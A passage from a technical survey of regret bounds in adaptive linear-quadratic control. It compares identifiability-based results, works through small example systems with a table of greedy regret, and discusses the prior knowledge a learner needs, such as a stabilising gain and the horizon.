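An error in the range does lasting harm. In the two-component system from the lower bound, the input moves x₂ with strength 1 and x₁ with strength θ. With no input penalty, a learner that estimates θ = 0 when θ is really 0.05 gets the range slightly wrong. It can settle on never using the input, which fits its model perfectly but loses θ²/17 per step, or about 0.00015. Over a million steps, the loss is about 150.

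### One system at a time or all at once

The bounds of Vignola and colleagues and of Liu both use controller identifiability, but neither implies the other. Vignola and colleagues' bound holds for any system that satisfies the condition, and their learner needs no nominal model, but the constant C depends on the system. Liu's bound has one constant for all systems in a ball, but the learner has to know the ball's centre, and the ball generally shrinks as T grows.

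The two-component system shows how much the constant can vary. Suppose only θ is unknown. The condition fails at θ = 0, where the best input is zero, and holds at every other θ. For small θ the best input is about −0.235θx₂, so each step gives about 0.055θ² units of information about θ, and greedy control has regret of roughly (1.06/θ²) log T.

| θ | Greedy regret divided by log T | Steps before greedy control beats using no input |
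|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 27 | 130,000 |
| 0.05 | 425 | 51 million |
| 0.01 | 10,600 | 44 billion |

For each θ in the table, regret is eventually logarithmic. But for each horizon T, some θ near T^(−1/4) is still in its slow early period when the run ends, so the worst-case regret over the family grows like √T, as the two-system proof showed. The logarithmic guarantee for each fixed system is therefore not useful to a designer who doesn't know how small θ might be.

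For minimum variance control with a known range, the constant C stays bounded over all systems that share bounds on norms and costs, as long as the input strengths are bounded away from zero. This holds because A is unrestricted, so every visible direction changes the closed loop by at least its own size.

A nearly invisible parameter can be harmless if it also has little effect on the optimal gain. In Liu's two-parameter family, ν becomes faintly visible once μ differs from zero, because the optimal gain is then no longer −0.3. Each unit of ν changes the closed loop by about 0.6μ and the optimal gain by about 0.25μ. Both effects vanish together as μ goes to zero, so the information about ν stays in proportion to the precision needed for control. In the two-component system, the effect on the gain stays at 0.235 while the information vanishes. The constant of Vignola and colleagues grows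 in both cases because it depends on how visible the parameters are, but not on how much they matter for control.

Liu's November paper on plants with noisy sensors builds its classification on this proportion, and an example with a cube-root rate shows how intermediate cases arise. In the example, one state z is fresh noise at every step, and a second state follows r(t+1) = a z(t) + b u(t) + noise, with a near 0 and b near 1. For small ε, the optimal controllers for the plants (a, b) = (ε, 1) and (ε + ε²/2, 1 + ε) differ by order ε². Under the first plant's controller, the readings of the two plants differ only in a variance, by order ε³, so each step gives information of order ε⁶. A run of T steps therefore can't separate the plants when ε is below about T^(−1/6). At that threshold, the squared difference between the controllers is of order ε⁴ = T^(−2/3), which adds regret of order T^(1/3)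 over the run. The split into logarithmic and square-root rates therefore applies to the shrinking balls Liu considers, while over a fixed family the rate can lie in between.

### What the learner must know beforehand

Controller identifiability depends on the true system, which the learner doesn't know, so in general the learner can't check it before the run. In some problems it follows from prior knowledge, such as knowing B, or knowing the range of B when R = 0. Knowing A is not enough, because the rank of the optimal gain still depends on the unknown B. Liu's theorem for shrinking balls avoids this problem because it requires the condition only at the nominal model.

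For a bounded family of plants with noisy sensors, the calculation in Liu's November paper can determine the rate in advance. It writes the Riccati equations as polynomials and applies quantifier elimination, an algebraic method for testing statements about all real numbers. The designer must supply exact coefficients. Quantifier elimination becomes very slow as the number of variables grows, so the calculation is practical only for small plants. It also assumes a positive definite input penalty, so it doesn't cover inputs that carry no penalty.

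Vignola and colleagues' algorithm needs a gain that stabilises the unknown system, the horizon T, and bounds on the norms and costs. It also needs a lower bound on the smallest nonzero effect that a parameter change has on the closed loop. This effect measures how close the system is to one where the condition might fail. For minimum variance control with a known range, the lower bound can be set to 1. The 2020 algorithm for known A did not need such a bound because it tested the gain as it ran.

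Vignola and colleagues expect that the horizon is not needed. The learner could return to greedy control after a fallback, as Jedra and Proutiere's does, and end each interval only when it has gathered enough data. They leave the proof and an extension to nonlinear systems to later work. For nonlinear systems, Wang and colleagues still require the optimal policy to reveal every parameter.

The stabilising gain is harder to do without. Liu gives a family of two-state plants, indexed by a parameter between −1 and 1, that no single linear time-invariant controller can stabilise. Liu's policy for noisy sensors therefore finds a controller during the run. It sends a strong pulse through each input in turn, estimates the plant's response and picks a group of models that fits. If an output or a planned input later exceeds a threshold, the policy starts again with stronger pulses and a higher threshold.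 These restarts add at most a multiple of log T to the expected regret, so they don't change its growth rate when that rate is at least logarithmic. The policy uses the horizon to set the size of the pulses and the thresholds.
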